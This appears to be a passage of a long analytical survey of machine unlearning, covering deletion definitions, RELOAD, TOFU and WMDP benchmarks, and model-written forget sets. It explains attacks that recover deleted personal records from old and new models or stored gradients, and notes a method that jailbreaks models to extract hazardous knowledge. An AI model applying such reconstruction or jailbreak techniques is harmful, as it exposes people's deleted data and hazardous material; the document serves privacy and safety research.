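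To meet this standard, the company has to track every use of the woman's data. It can't share the data with anyone, although a weaker version of the standard allows sharing with recipients who also delete on request. It also can't keep any record that it deleted something, which would rule out the record of erasure requests that the EDPB expects controllers to keep for restoring backups. Garg and colleagues mention a possible variant that would let the company record that it deleted data, but not what the data was. They assume the company is honest, since a dishonest one could make a secret copy.

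Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, object that this standard forbids any service through which people learn about each other. On a public bulletin board, others read the woman's posts before she deletes them, which they could not have done in the imaginary world. The paper instead proposes "deletion-as-control", which lets the company use her data freely until she asks for erasure. After that, the company's memory must have a plausible explanation based only on what everyone else has sent it. If Bob reposted her post under his own name, his copy may stay, but the company must remove the original. An earlier, looser definition would have let the company keep the original too, once anyone had read it.

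A company can satisfy deletion-as-control by training with differential privacy and then deleting the dataset, without changing the model when someone asks for erasure. If all 500,000 users of the health app asked for erasure, the model would stay just as accurate, whereas retraining without them would produce a model that had learned nothing. Some of those users might not regard this as erasure. The argument for it is that no individual had much influence on the model, so there is little to remove. Cohen and colleagues note that it is legally unsettled whether a model trained this way counts as personal data.

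Hidden memory can also leak slowly. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) proves that for every ε above zero, there is a certified method that eventually reveals a deleted record to someone who observes enough later releases. The company keeps information about the record in a secret state that slightly affects each release. Suppose each new model contains a random bit that has a 52.5% chance of being 1 if the woman had diabetes and a 47.5% chance if she didn't. Each release satisfies ε = 0.1, but an observer who guesses based on the more frequent bit would be right about 94% of the time after 1,000 releases and about 99% of the time after 2,500.

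Chourasia and Shah's theorem shows that a certificate for each release isn't enough if the company keeps a state that it doesn't clean. It doesn't show that practical methods leak, because they designed the method in their proof to do so. The private, noise-free model in Shang and colleagues' scheme is such a state, which is why the scheme's stricter certificate covers the whole series of releases. Chourasia and Shah instead require the company to work only from the published model and the current database. The method they propose continues noisy training on the remaining records, so it still needs the retain set.

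Chourasia and Shah also found a leak that retraining can't prevent, because it comes from other people's decisions to leave the dataset. Suppose a model is the sum of its records, and the dataset is either {−2, −1, 2} or {−2, 1, 2}. The first sum is −1 and the second is 1. If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative number leaves. Otherwise, everyone with a positive number leaves. The retrained model is then 2 in the first case and −2 in the second. Someone who knows how people react, but sees only the retrained model, can tell whether the dataset once contained −1 or 1. Chourasia and Shah prove that preventing such leaks requires protecting the privacy of people who are still in the dataset, for example with differential privacy.

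Lu and colleagues relax the usual definition of unlearning, on the grounds that an attacker can't steal data the company no longer has. Under their "system-aware" unlearning, the company's stored state after a deletion must look as though it had started with a smaller dataset that never included the person. Suppose the company trains on 1,000 records chosen at random from 500,000 and discards the rest. If one of the 1,000 people leaves, it retrains on the other 999. This meets the system-aware definition but not the usual one, because retraining from scratch would have drawn a new sample of 1,000. Under the system-aware definition, deleting any of the 499,000 people outside the sample requires no change to the model.

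This gives companies a reason to store less. Lu and colleagues used it to build an exact method for linear classifiers whose memory grows more slowly than the dataset, which is impossible under the usual definition. The method can do this because its result may differ from retraining on all the remaining original data. If the first clinic stores only the scores 3 and 5, removing the 3 correctly gives 5. But if both patients leave, the clinic has no positive examples stored and the model no longer detects the disease, whereas retraining would have given 9. Only a limited number of people can therefore leave before the model loses accuracy.

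The smaller store can also reveal that someone's data was deleted. If the patient who scored 3 had never attended, the clinic's rule of storing the two lowest scores would have kept 5 and 9. After her score is deleted, the clinic holds only the 5, so the missing second score shows that somebody left. Revealing a deletion in this way would violate Garg and colleagues' definition.

### Comparing the old model with the new one

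These definitions also disagree about old models. In the example of the five ages, the mean was 40 before the deletion and 35 afterwards. Anyone who has both numbers and knows how many people each one covers can calculate the missing age:

5 × 40 − 4 × 35 = 60

The new mean is exactly what retraining would give, so better unlearning can't prevent this. Publishing the old mean already violated Garg and colleagues' definition. Deletion-as-control permits it, because the information had reached other people before the request. Chourasia and Shah leave such comparisons out of their analysis, arguing that the right to be forgotten doesn't cover what a company published before the request. But a copy of the old model on the company's own servers is still stored data, and the company can delete it.

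The same subtraction works on models with many weights. In *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker has the weights of a linear regression model before and after one person's data is removed, plus public data from a similar population. The attacker uses the public data to estimate the model's curvature and multiplies it by the change in the weights. The result is the deleted record with every entry multiplied by the same unknown factor. Most linear models include a constant input that equals 1 for everyone, so its entry in the result reveals the factor. If the result is 120 for age and 2 for the constant, the person was 120/2 = 60 years old.

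Bertran and colleagues retrained each model from scratch, so the attack didn't depend on flawed unlearning. On classifiers of small photographs, it produced images that closely resembled the deleted ones. An ordinary membership inference attack on a ridge regression model of census incomes did little better than guessing. Simple models like these usually leak little about individuals, so deletion can be their main privacy risk.

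Deleting several people at once makes the calculation harder. If the 60-year-old and the 20-year-old leave together, the mean stays at 40, and the comparison reveals only that their ages add up to 80. Batching therefore gives people some privacy in exchange for a longer wait, but *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* reports that membership inference can still work when a group leaves together.

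Language models are vulnerable too. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu and Pang (2025) extracted passages from the removed data by using the model from before exact unlearning to guide the text generated by the model from after it. They also demonstrated the attack on a simulated set of medical diagnoses.

Erasing one person's data can also increase the privacy risk for people who never asked for erasure. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes an attack that compares a model's predictions before and after unlearning to sort records into those removed, those still in the training data and those never used. Tests on five unlearning methods and six datasets showed that unlearning can make the remaining records easier to identify. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) found that access to both the original and unlearned models gives an attacker more information about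 the remaining records than either model alone.

Differential privacy limits what such comparisons reveal, but makes the model less accurate. Without it, the main protection is still to delete every copy of the old model, which a company can't do if anyone could download it.

Comparing the old model with the new one can help show that the unlearning worked, which is also a reason to keep the old model. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) points out that a difference between the models large enough to prove deletion is also large enough to reveal whose data the old model contained. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) adds that someone with both versions can identify the people whose data was removed, even when the new model alone shows no sign of them. Ordinary users of an online service don't normally have both versions, but the company or a regulator may. Whoever keeps the old model as evidence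 has to protect it as carefully as the deleted records.

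## Experiments on unlearning after the records have been deleted

A company that stores the right information during training can delete a person's records on the day she asks and remove their influence from the model later. Newatia and colleagues tested this with RELOAD, an algorithm that uses a single gradient, saved at the end of training, in place of the deleted records. On small image classifiers, RELOAD often produced a model closer to a retrained one than methods that use the records did. However, if only one person's records were deleted, the company can calculate her gradient from the saved gradient and everyone else's data. With some models, that is enough to recover her record exactly.

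### How RELOAD works

The gradient over a whole dataset is the sum of the gradients of its records, so a company that knows the total can find the forget set's share by subtraction:

gradient on the forget set = stored total − gradient on the retain set

RELOAD uses this as follows:

1. When training ends, the company calculates the gradient on all the training data and stores it.
2. When someone asks for erasure, the company deletes her records.
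3. It calculates the gradient on the retain set and subtracts it from the stored total.
4. It takes one step of gradient ascent along the difference.
5. It scores every weight for its connection to the deleted records and resets the lowest-scoring ones, 10% in the main image tests.
6. It trains the model on the retain set until accuracy recovers.

In the example of the five ages, the weight is 40 and the gradients for ages 20 to 60 are 40, 20, 0, −20 and −40. The company stores their sum, 0. After it deletes the 60, the other four gradients add up to 40, and subtracting this from the stored sum gives −40. With a step size of one eighth, the weight then moves to the correct mean, 35, as in ordinary gradient ascent.

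Like any saved gradient, the stored total is good for only one step. In a deep network, one step leaves much of the forgotten data's influence in place, so RELOAD also resets weights. The score for each weight is

(|gradient on the forget set| + ε) / (|gradient on all the data| + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A low score means that moving the weight would hardly change the error on the deleted records. Newatia and colleagues take this as a sign that training has already fitted the weight closely to those records. But a weight that has nothing to do with the records would also score low. They tested RELOAD without the ascent step and with other scoring formulas, but they didn't try resetting the same number of weights at random, so it is unclear how much the score contributes.

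The reset does a lot of damage to the network. In one test, RELOAD was used to make a classifier of house numbers forget the digit 8. The network still classified an example image as an 8 after the ascent step, and only the reset changed the prediction to 2. In another run, the network gave nearly every image the same label after the reset, and the final training restored its ability to recognize the other digits. That training needs the whole retain set. In a test on CIFAR-10, using half of the set brought accuracy on the retained images back to only 66%, and using a tenth brought it back to 32%.

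The stored gradient has one number per weight, so for a model with 7 billion weights it takes up 28 gigabytes at ordinary precision. Halving the precision made no measurable difference in a test that removed 6,000 images. If the company fine-tunes the model, it has to recalculate the gradient over the old and new training data. Newatia and colleagues accept that the company must then keep its training set for as long as the model is in use. They argue that companies usually do this anyway, but that is a weak defence under the GDPR's storage limitation principle.

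### Results on image classifiers

The main test removed a random 10% of the training images from ResNet-18, a standard image network. A retrained model got 74.9% of the removed CIFAR-100 images right. The table shows how far each method's accuracy on those images was from the retrained model's, in percentage points:

| Method | Reads the forget set | Gap on CIFAR-100 | Gap on CIFAR-10 | Time on CIFAR-100, compared with retraining |
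|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELOAD | No | 0.30 | 1.83 | 12% |
| Further training on the retain set | No | 16.46 | 1.45 | 27% |
| Resetting the last layers, then training only those | No | 17.93 | 3.83 | 21% |
| SalUn, which changes only selected weights | Yes | 13.14 | 3.68 | 16% |
| Gradient ascent | Yes | 18.77 | 3.86 | Under 1% |

RELOAD's result on CIFAR-100 is impressive, but gradient ascent was a weak baseline. After gradient ascent, the model apparently still classified about 93.7% of the removed images correctly, compared with 93.8% of the retained ones, so it had forgotten almost nothing.

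A small gap doesn't prove that RELOAD forgot the images either. The tables give accuracy on removed and retained training images but not on new ones. Suppose the reset lowered accuracy on new images to 65%. A model that scored 75% on the removed images would then still remember some of them, even though it matched the retrained model's score. Such a loss is possible. In a related experiment on other networks, RELOAD removed the effect of 100 deliberately corrupted training images, even when the company had found only 10 of them, but accuracy on new images fell by 7.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.2 points on CIFAR-100.

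A membership inference test could detect the remaining memory, but the 2017 attack that Newatia and colleagues used gave odd results. The attack should do no better than guessing, or 50%, on a retrained model, which has never seen the removed images. It scored 83% when the team removed 100 images from one CIFAR-100 class, so it was presumably detecting something other than membership. On CIFAR-10, an unlearning method called SSD ruined the model, cutting accuracy on the retained images to 20%, yet its membership score was within 0.01 of the retrained model's. The test is therefore weak evidence that RELOAD protects anyone's privacy.

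The tests on ordinary image unlearning removed at least 100 images each, so they don't show how RELOAD handles a single record. When the forget set was 100 images from one CIFAR-100 class, RELOAD's gap was 3.44 points. Some figures for larger deletions can't be right. In the results for removing 30%, the retrained model's accuracy on the removed images is 94.40% for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but in the 10% test it was 74.9% on CIFAR-100. The 30% results also list the same set of scores for all six combinations of dataset and network when measuring how far predictions differ from the retrained model's.

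The team searched for good step sizes for RELOAD and studied their effect on the gap from retraining, which requires both the removed images and a retrained model. A company that had deleted the records would have neither, so it would find this approach hard to copy. It could instead tune RELOAD on records it may lawfully keep, by retraining once without them and adjusting the settings until the results match. It would then have to assume that the same settings work for the deleted records.

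A RELOAD run costs 12% as much as retraining, so about eight runs cost as much as retraining once. A company that receives frequent deletion requests would still have a reason to batch them. The deleted rows would at least be gone from the database while the company waited to run the batch, as they would be if it retrained.

### What the language-model version reads

Calculating a gradient over all of a large language model's training data is too expensive, so the version of RELOAD for language models stores no gradient. It asks the model about the person instead:

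1. The company puts questions about her to the model and collects the answers.
2. It sends the answers to a second model, which writes a prompt designed to draw out everything the first one knows. The experiments used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku through its online service.
3. The first model answers the new prompt, and the company takes one step of gradient ascent on that answer.
4. The company resets the chosen weights and trains the model on a small sample of the retain set.

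The company doesn't need the original records, but it needs to know whom to ask about, and it creates new text about her. If the answers are accurate, they are a partial copy of her data, and the company has sent them to another business. A local model could do the same job without the disclosure. If the answers are wrong, the ascent step makes the model less likely to produce those false statements, which may have little effect on any true information it holds. Newatia and colleagues acknowledge that this version gives weaker privacy because it reveals what the company is trying to remove.

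They tested it on TOFU, a 2024 benchmark from other researchers. It contains 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. A developer fine-tunes a model on all of them, then tries to make it forget some of the authors. Because the authors don't exist, a model fine-tuned without their data contains no information about them, so it can serve as a clean retrained model for comparison.

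TOFU measures forgetting with a statistical test that compares the unlearned and retrained models' scores on questions about the removed authors. The result, called forget quality, is a p-value. A value near zero means the test can tell the two models apart, and a higher value means it can't. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights:

| Authors removed | Forget quality with RELOAD | Change in usefulness with RELOAD | Change in usefulness with retraining |
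|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.40 | +0.07 | −0.01 |
| 5% | 0.55 | −0.29 | −0.02 |
| 10% | 0.70 | −0.34 | −0.02 |

RELOAD passed the test for forgetting at every size, but at 5% and 10% it seriously damaged the rest of the model. Gradient ascent lost 0.63 on the usefulness score, apparently all of it, so a loss of 0.34 is about half. Newatia and colleagues suspect that their samples of the retain set, of at most 195 examples each, were too small. The sample had more examples than there were questions about the removed authors at 1%, but fewer at 5% and 10%. The 1% run took eight minutes on one graphics processor.

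A forget quality of 0.40 is a p-value, not the share of the material that the model forgot. Removing 1% of the authors involves only two people and 40 questions, so the test can miss large differences. With 40 scores from each model, a p-value of 0.40 corresponds to a gap of about 20 percentage points where the two distributions differ most. The gap would have to reach about 30 points for the test to detect it at the usual 5% level.

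A method called ECO got the best score at 1%, 0.99. It is in practice a filter that corrupts prompts about the removed authors before they reach the model and leaves the weights unchanged. A company therefore can't use TOFU to determine whether it has removed someone from the weights or only stopped the system from answering questions about her.

### Recovering a record from the gradient

Newatia and colleagues argue that recovering a deleted record from the stored gradient should be difficult in practice, though they don't claim it is impossible. To use known attacks, an attacker needs to know how many records went into a gradient. Some attacks also rely on no two records having the same label. Even when attackers do reconstruct images, the results are usually unrecognisable.

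These reasons apply to attacks on the stored total. Once the company deletes one woman's record, it can subtract the gradient of everyone else's data from that total, and the difference is her gradient alone. The company then knows that the gradient comes from a single record, which can't share its label with another. In the example with five ages, the difference was −40. The gradient of the loss for age x is 2(40 − x), so x must be 60.

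Larger models can be just as revealing. In a fully connected layer, each neuron multiplies every input by a weight and adds a constant. For a single record, the gradient for each weight is the input multiplied by an error signal, and the gradient for the constant is the error signal, so dividing the first by the second gives the input. If the gradient is 2.4 for the weight on age and 0.04 for the constant, the person is 60. If the diabetes model begins with such a layer, the company can recover every value it fed into the model about the woman, as long as at least one neuron's error signal is large enough to measure. If two people leave together, the division gives a weighted average of their values, which is harder to separate.

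Image networks usually begin with a different kind of layer, so an attacker has to start with a random image and adjust it until its gradient matches the record's. Training makes this harder, because a record that the model already fits perfectly has a gradient close to zero, which rounding errors can hide. This supports using RELOAD on networks that get almost all of their training images right.

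Even so, attackers have reconstructed images from gradients taken after training. In *Verifiably Forgotten?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied models that several organisations train together. As proof of unlearning, they gave an auditor the difference between each forgotten image's gradients on the old and the new model. The auditor trained a separate network on other images to turn such differences back into pictures. On CIFAR-10, the error in the reconstructed pictures was more than 88% lower than with an earlier attack. The auditor's attack needs other images to learn from, and a company that uses RELOAD has such images in the retain set. The proposed defence changes the gradient's direction and preserves its length, but RELOAD needs the original direction for its ascent step.

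*Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (2024) described an earlier attack that estimated the deleted record's gradient by comparing a model's weights before and after unlearning. RELOAD's subtraction gives the gradient itself, apart from rounding and any randomness in how the network processes the data. According to *UnlearnShield* (2026), defences that hide records by mixing several together don't work when someone wants to delete a single image.

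Text once seemed safer than images because words can't be adjusted gradually, as pixel colours can. Recent attacks have overcome much of that difficulty, and *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) describes the best of them as recovering text almost perfectly. In *SOMP*, Li and Li (2026) attacked language models with up to 8 billion weights. Their attack uses the gradient to narrow down the possible words, builds candidate sentences from them, and looks for the few sentences whose gradients add up to the observed one. It recovered meaningful text even from gradients that combined 128 passages. *MineGrad* (2026) recovered text from the summed gradients of two users, including a message about exercise and calories.

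These attacks assume that someone intercepts a gradient during training, and nobody appears to have tried them on RELOAD's stored gradient. Summing gradients over 500,000 people probably protects everyone still in the dataset. It gives the least protection to a person who is the only one leaving, although RELOAD is meant to protect her.

### Whether the stored gradient is personal data

A stored gradient is personal data if somebody could extract information about a person from it by means reasonably likely to be used. The company already has the model, the retain set and a record of who asked for erasure. If its model begins with a fully connected layer, the company could recover the woman's record with one subtraction and one division, so calling the gradient anonymous would be hard to defend. The company would have a better argument for a deep image network, but it should try to reconstruct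 some records itself before claiming anonymity.

If the gradient is personal data, her right to erasure covers it too. The company then faces a milder form of the original conflict, because it is keeping information about her in order to remove her from the model. Newatia and colleagues say that RELOAD stops dataset risk from building up once the company has deleted the records. That is true if a thief steals only the database, but one who also takes the stored gradient and the model may be able to recover what the company deleted. They also say that the GDPR permits temporary retention for unlearning, but the law doesn't clearly permit this.

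Destroying the stored gradient early may not help much. In the example of the five ages, the gradient was zero, as it is whenever training has reached an exact minimum, so anyone could have guessed it and recovered the 60 from the old weight and the remaining ages. A deep network's total gradient isn't exactly zero, so the stored copy makes the recovery more accurate, but someone with the old model and the retain set may still be able to recover something without it.

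The safest arrangement shortens the time in which all three exist together. Steps 3 to 5 of RELOAD need only one pass through the retain set, so a company with a modest dataset could finish them on the day of the request and then destroy the stored gradient and the difference, leaving only ordinary training on other people's data. But the damaged model isn't usable until that training ends, and some of the exposure continues if the company keeps the old model running until then. A company could also add noise to the gradient before storing it, which would hide individuals better but make the ascent step and the scores less accurate.

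### Further training and stored updates

The simplest alternative is to delete the records and continue training on the retain set, without a stored gradient. In the image tests, this slightly beat RELOAD on CIFAR-10 but did far worse on CIFAR-100. The original model already fits the retained images well, so their gradients are small and do little to remove what the model learned from the deleted images. A company can't tell from the method alone which result it will get. The certified version by Koloskova and colleagues avoids this problem by adding enough noise to disrupt the old weights, but this lowers accuracy.

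A company could also save the change that each small batch of records made to the weights during training, and later subtract the changes from batches that included the woman's records. Researchers proposed this in 2021 as "amnesiac" unlearning. The result differs from retraining, as an example with two ages shows. Suppose the weight starts at 0 and training takes one step on the age 60 and one on the age 20, with a step size of 0.1. The first step adds 12 and the second adds 1.6, for a total of 13.6. Subtracting the first change leaves 1.6, but training on the 20 alone would have given 4. The second change was too small because the 60 had already moved the weight.

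The saved changes also reveal the data. Anyone who knows that the weight started at 0 and that the first step added 12 can work out that the age was 60. In practice each change comes from a batch of perhaps a few hundred records, but Li and Li recovered text from batches not much smaller. Each saved change is as large as the model, so a thousand of them for a model with 7 billion weights would fill 28 terabytes. RELOAD stores only a single gradient over the whole dataset, which takes less space and reveals less.

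### Unlearning with synthetic images

Some methods need only the trained model and the name of the class to forget, and replace all the training data with artificial images. Researchers call this zero-shot or data-free unlearning. One network, the generator, makes images that resemble the training data. A new network, the student, learns to copy the answers that the original model, the teacher, gives for these images. To make the student forget a class, an earlier method called GKT discards any image to which the teacher gives more than a 1% chance of belonging to that class.

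This filter gradually leaves the student with fewer images to learn from. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient Data-Free Unlearning*, explain that the generator is trained to make images on which the teacher and student disagree. Because the student never learns the forbidden class, they disagree most about images of that class, so the generator makes more and more images that the filter discards. The filter also removes useful images that only slightly resemble the forbidden class.

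The team made two changes. They penalised the generator for making images of the forbidden class, and they kept every image but edited the teacher's scores. Suppose the teacher scores an image 6 for the class to forget, 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for bird. The edit lowers the 6 to 0, the lowest of the four scores, and shares the 6 points equally among the other classes. The student learns from scores of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 2 for bird.

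Both methods reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero. The new method preserved more of the rest:

| Accuracy on the remaining classes | GKT | New method | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, simple network | 57.6% | 86.0% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 58.1% | 83.3% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 59.7% | 62.1% | 70.4% |

A model with zero accuracy on a forgotten class can still hold information about it. The ResNet-18 student relearned a forgotten CIFAR-10 class in 28% of the training steps that a retrained model needed, so it had probably kept some related information. In another experiment, the team discarded only the images that the teacher would have assigned to the forbidden class and left the teacher's scores on the remaining images unedited. On CIFAR-10, the simple student still recognised about 66% of real images from the forbidden class, because it had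 learned from the small scores that the teacher gave that class on other images.

These methods would suit few erasure requests, because they remove whole classes. They could remove a person from a face-recognition system that treats each employee as a class, though the system would become somewhat less accurate for everyone else. They couldn't remove just the woman in the diabetes dataset, because she has no class of her own. If the company has no data at all, it also can't specify which record to remove. That makes its position worse than in forget-only unlearning, where it still has the record. Even then, Radić and colleagues proved, the model and the record together may not determine the right result.

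### What small benchmarks can show about deployed models

Small benchmarks make it possible to compare unlearning with retraining. Newatia and colleagues could repeat their image tests with ten different random starts because each network took little compute to train. But further training beat RELOAD on one collection of small photographs and lost to it on another, so neither result reliably predicts how the two methods would compare on a model with billions of weights and different data.

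The size of the deletions also matters, because real requests arrive one or a few at a time, while deleting 10% of the health app's data would remove 50,000 users at once. Average accuracy over thousands of images can match a retrained model's even if the unlearned model still retains some of those images perfectly. To measure the effect on one person's record, researchers would have to train many models with it and many without it, and compare their outputs on that record.

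TOFU's invented authors make the comparison clean but unlike most real cases. The model learns about them from question-and-answer pairs in one late stage of training. A real person may appear on dozens of web pages used much earlier in training, and other people's pages may repeat the same facts. Each test also removed only one forget set from a fresh model, so the results don't show whether errors build up over a year of requests.

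Theory doesn't yet fill these gaps. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, notes that most theoretical work on unlearning covers convex models with relatively few weights, and that the accuracy and certifiability of most methods "remain poorly understood". A company can get better evidence from a rehearsal on its own data, but only if it can afford to retrain its model once.

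## Hazardous and illegal material that developers may not hold

A company can practice unlearning on its own records only if it is allowed to keep some of them. Possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime, so a company cannot keep them for this purpose. Detailed material on biological weapons or cyberattacks is often legal to hold, but every copy could reach someone who would use it. Developers want to remove the influence of both kinds of material from their models, but the standard methods need a forget set.

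Both cases differ from an erasure request. The woman's diabetes record does no harm in her doctor's files, and she objects only to one company's use of it. Hazardous material can endanger other people wherever a copy exists. A developer may also act without a request, because its own tests raise concerns or because the law requires it to reduce a risk. Marino and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to mitigate that risk. An early draft of the accompanying code of practice listed cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as examples. This duty concerns what a model can do rather than particular records.

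The developer usually can't list the records anyway. A model may have learned virology from thousands of overlapping papers, so deleting a few changes little. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, distinguish the "real" forget set, which contains the training passages on a topic, from an "ideal" one, which adds every other text with the same information. By that standard, a developer doesn't need the original passages if it can find or write others that cover the same knowledge. Such a substitute is called a proxy forget set.

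### The WMDP forget sets

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the forget sets that researchers still use for dangerous knowledge. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, began as 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. A model that answers few of them correctly probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score doesn't prove that a model could help one.

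A public list of the most dangerous facts would help attackers, so the WMDP team wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of those facts. The team removed questions that experts flagged as sensitive, and two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question. Lawyers then reviewed the publication for compliance with US export controls. According to Ecosyste.ms' *The WMDP Benchmark*, a copy of the project's documentation, the team later cut the set to 3,668 questions, partly because some biology questions posed too little risk.

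For the biology forget set, the team collected the research papers it had used to write the questions. For the cybersecurity set, it searched the code-sharing site GitHub by keyword, had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for practical detail about attacks, and kept only those that scored 9 or more. It made no forget set for chemistry because it was less sure that the safety benefit would outweigh the damage to the model.

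Both sets are already proxies for the hazardous text in the models' training data. Li and colleagues think many of the biology papers were probably in that data, but they had no list of its contents. The "real" forget data that later studies compare with synthetic text on WMDP was therefore selected by experts, and there is no model retrained without the hazardous text to show the correct result.

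The team's unlearning method, CUT, changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it reads. The developer first compares the activations for a prompt that describes the model as a novice in the subject with those for a prompt that describes it as an expert. The difference gives a "novice direction". Training then reduces two errors together:

forget error = ‖new activations on hazardous text − (old activations + c × novice direction)‖²

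retain error = ‖new activations on ordinary text − old activations‖²

The constant c sets how far to push. Like gradient ascent, the method reads the hazardous text throughout the run. The team later simplified it and renamed it RMU. These are the original method's results on two open models, in percent, where guessing would score about 25:

| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
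|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| Hazardous chemistry (no forget set) | 44.2 | 40.5 | 54.4 | 50.2 |
| General knowledge | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| Ordinary virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |

The chemistry scores barely changed, so a forget set has to cover the subject that the developer wants to remove. The virology scores show that the models lost introductory knowledge that a medical student would need, because the method couldn't separate it from the hazardous part of the subject.

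Li and colleagues also tested the models on 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. Accuracy on these questions was similar to accuracy on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is good evidence that a developer can remove more dangerous knowledge by training on related but less dangerous material. But the private questions came from the same project and the same subject areas, and multiple-choice answers don't show whether a model could guide someone through a long task.

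Suppressed knowledge can often be recovered, and Li and colleagues say that their method doesn't protect models whose weights anyone can download. But researchers still use the WMDP benchmark. *UnlearningSoup* (September 2026) runs its WMDP tests on Zephyr-7B, which is far less capable than current models.

### Who may hold the hazardous text

Applicants request access to the biology papers through a form that the Center for AI Safety runs with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They give their name and institutions, list every collaborator who may see the papers, and name the principal investigator if they are academics. They also agree not to share the dataset with anyone else without permission, but that condition doesn't set a date for destroying it. The *WMDP Benchmark* page on Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share datasets, lists about 24,500 entries in the biology set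 and 1,000 in the cybersecurity set.

The papers come from PubMed, a public index of medical research, so a determined person could find many of them without the form. The restriction mainly keeps people from getting the experts' selection, which would save an attacker the work of searching. This is a reason to control a forget set even if all its documents are public.

No common rule seems to limit how long a developer may keep such a collection. Export controls can restrict whom it shares technical information with, but they don't limit how long it keeps that information, as the GDPR's storage limitation principle does for personal data. The developer can therefore keep a forget set for the next model, but it can't easily justify keeping the woman's health record for that purpose.

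A developer may even want to keep the old model. Li and colleagues suggest giving ordinary users the unlearned version and approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, the original. When the removed data is personal, the old model is a leftover copy that the company should delete, but a model with hazardous knowledge remains useful to defenders. The developer therefore has to protect the original for as long as approved users have access to it.

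### Forget sets written by a model

Experts are expensive, and a new subject needs new ones. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, replaced them with GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. The developer supplies only the name of a subject, and the model does the rest:

1. It divides the subject into 10 subdomains.
2. For each subdomain, it writes 20 bullet points at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD, which makes 800.
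3. It writes five short textbook chapters on each bullet point, which makes 4,000.
4. A program splits the chapters into sentences and keeps the 20,000 longest.

The team compared this "textbook" with three alternatives: the WMDP forget sets, a simpler set of facts that GPT-4o-mini listed when given a keyword, and passages that it picked out of two large public text collections. They ran three unlearning methods on two models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Averaging the six results for each forget set gives the following:

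| Forget set | Biology score afterwards | Change in general ability | Cybersecurity score afterwards | Change in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert selection (WMDP) | 34% | −5% | 26% | −10% |
| Model-written textbook | 38% | −9% | 27% | −4% |
| Keyword facts | 54% | −4% | 31% | −2% |
| Passages filtered from public text | 37% | −17% | 33% | −10% |

The models initially scored about 69% on the biology questions and 44% on the cybersecurity ones. Changes in general ability are relative to the original model's scores on three ordinary benchmarks.

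For cybersecurity, the textbook was about as good as the expert selection. It reduced general ability less, but mostly because of one combination, in which unlearning with the expert set cut Mistral's general ability by a third. For biology, the expert papers did better in five of the six combinations on the team's measure, which weights forgetting and general ability equally. The gap was widest with RMU on Llama, where the expert papers lowered the biology score from 71% to 28% and the textbook lowered it only to 49%. Zhu and colleagues call their results "comparable" overall, which is too generous for biology.

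Keyword facts were the least reliable. They worked well on cybersecurity with Mistral but left Llama's biology score at 71% with one method and 67% with another. Zhu and colleagues attribute much of the textbook's advantage to its variety. When they removed steps from the writing process, the sentences became more alike.

They also tried to make the models forget the Harry Potter novels, where the original text was available for comparison. The textbook worked better than excerpts from the novels. This makes sense if the goal is to stop a model from answering questions about the story, because a summary covers more of the plot than a few excerpts. The result doesn't show that a synthetic substitute would work for the woman's health record, since no general text about diabetes contains her blood pressure.

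A developer without hazardous data would find part of this experiment hard to repeat. For every forget set, the team tried different settings and kept the three that scored best on a measure that included the WMDP questions. People who know the material have to write such questions for each new subject.

Xu and colleagues generated the forget set with the same model that was due to forget it, since a model can only lose information it already holds. Their system, BiForget, first prompts the model for a list of items in the subject and then for passages about each item, stopping when new passages add almost no variety. It then uses jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, to draw out material that ordinary prompts miss. It also keeps question-and-answer pairs to which the model assigns unusually high probability, a sign that it may have memorised them.

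On the Harry Potter task, BiForget needed half as much text as earlier sets, and its passages scored higher on relevance and variety. The relevance score needs some caution because it measures distance on a two-dimensional map of the passages. The map was made with t-SNE, a technique that keeps neighbouring points close together but can distort longer distances.

On dangerous subjects, this method produces more hazardous material the better it works. Jailbreaking a model for its most hazardous knowledge creates a dataset that the developer would rather not store. The developer can delete the set after the run and generate another as long as it keeps the original model. Developers cannot use the method for abuse images, because generating them is also a crime in the UK.

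BiForget can also target a single statement by asking the model to reword it in many ways. But the developer has to supply the statement, so this doesn't help a company that has already deleted the record. The data-free methods for image classifiers have the same limitation, since they need at least the name of a class.

### Filtering before training

A developer that removes hazardous text before training has nothing to unlearn later, so it doesn't need to keep a forget set. Researchers have tested filtering by training language models from scratch on unfiltered text and on text cleaned with a weaker or a stronger filter. They then fine-tuned the models on up to 300 million tokens of material chosen to teach the biological knowledge the filters had targeted. The filtered models resisted this much better than the unfiltered one, and filtering did little harm to their general ability. However,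 a filtered model can still use a hazardous document that someone gives it along with a question.

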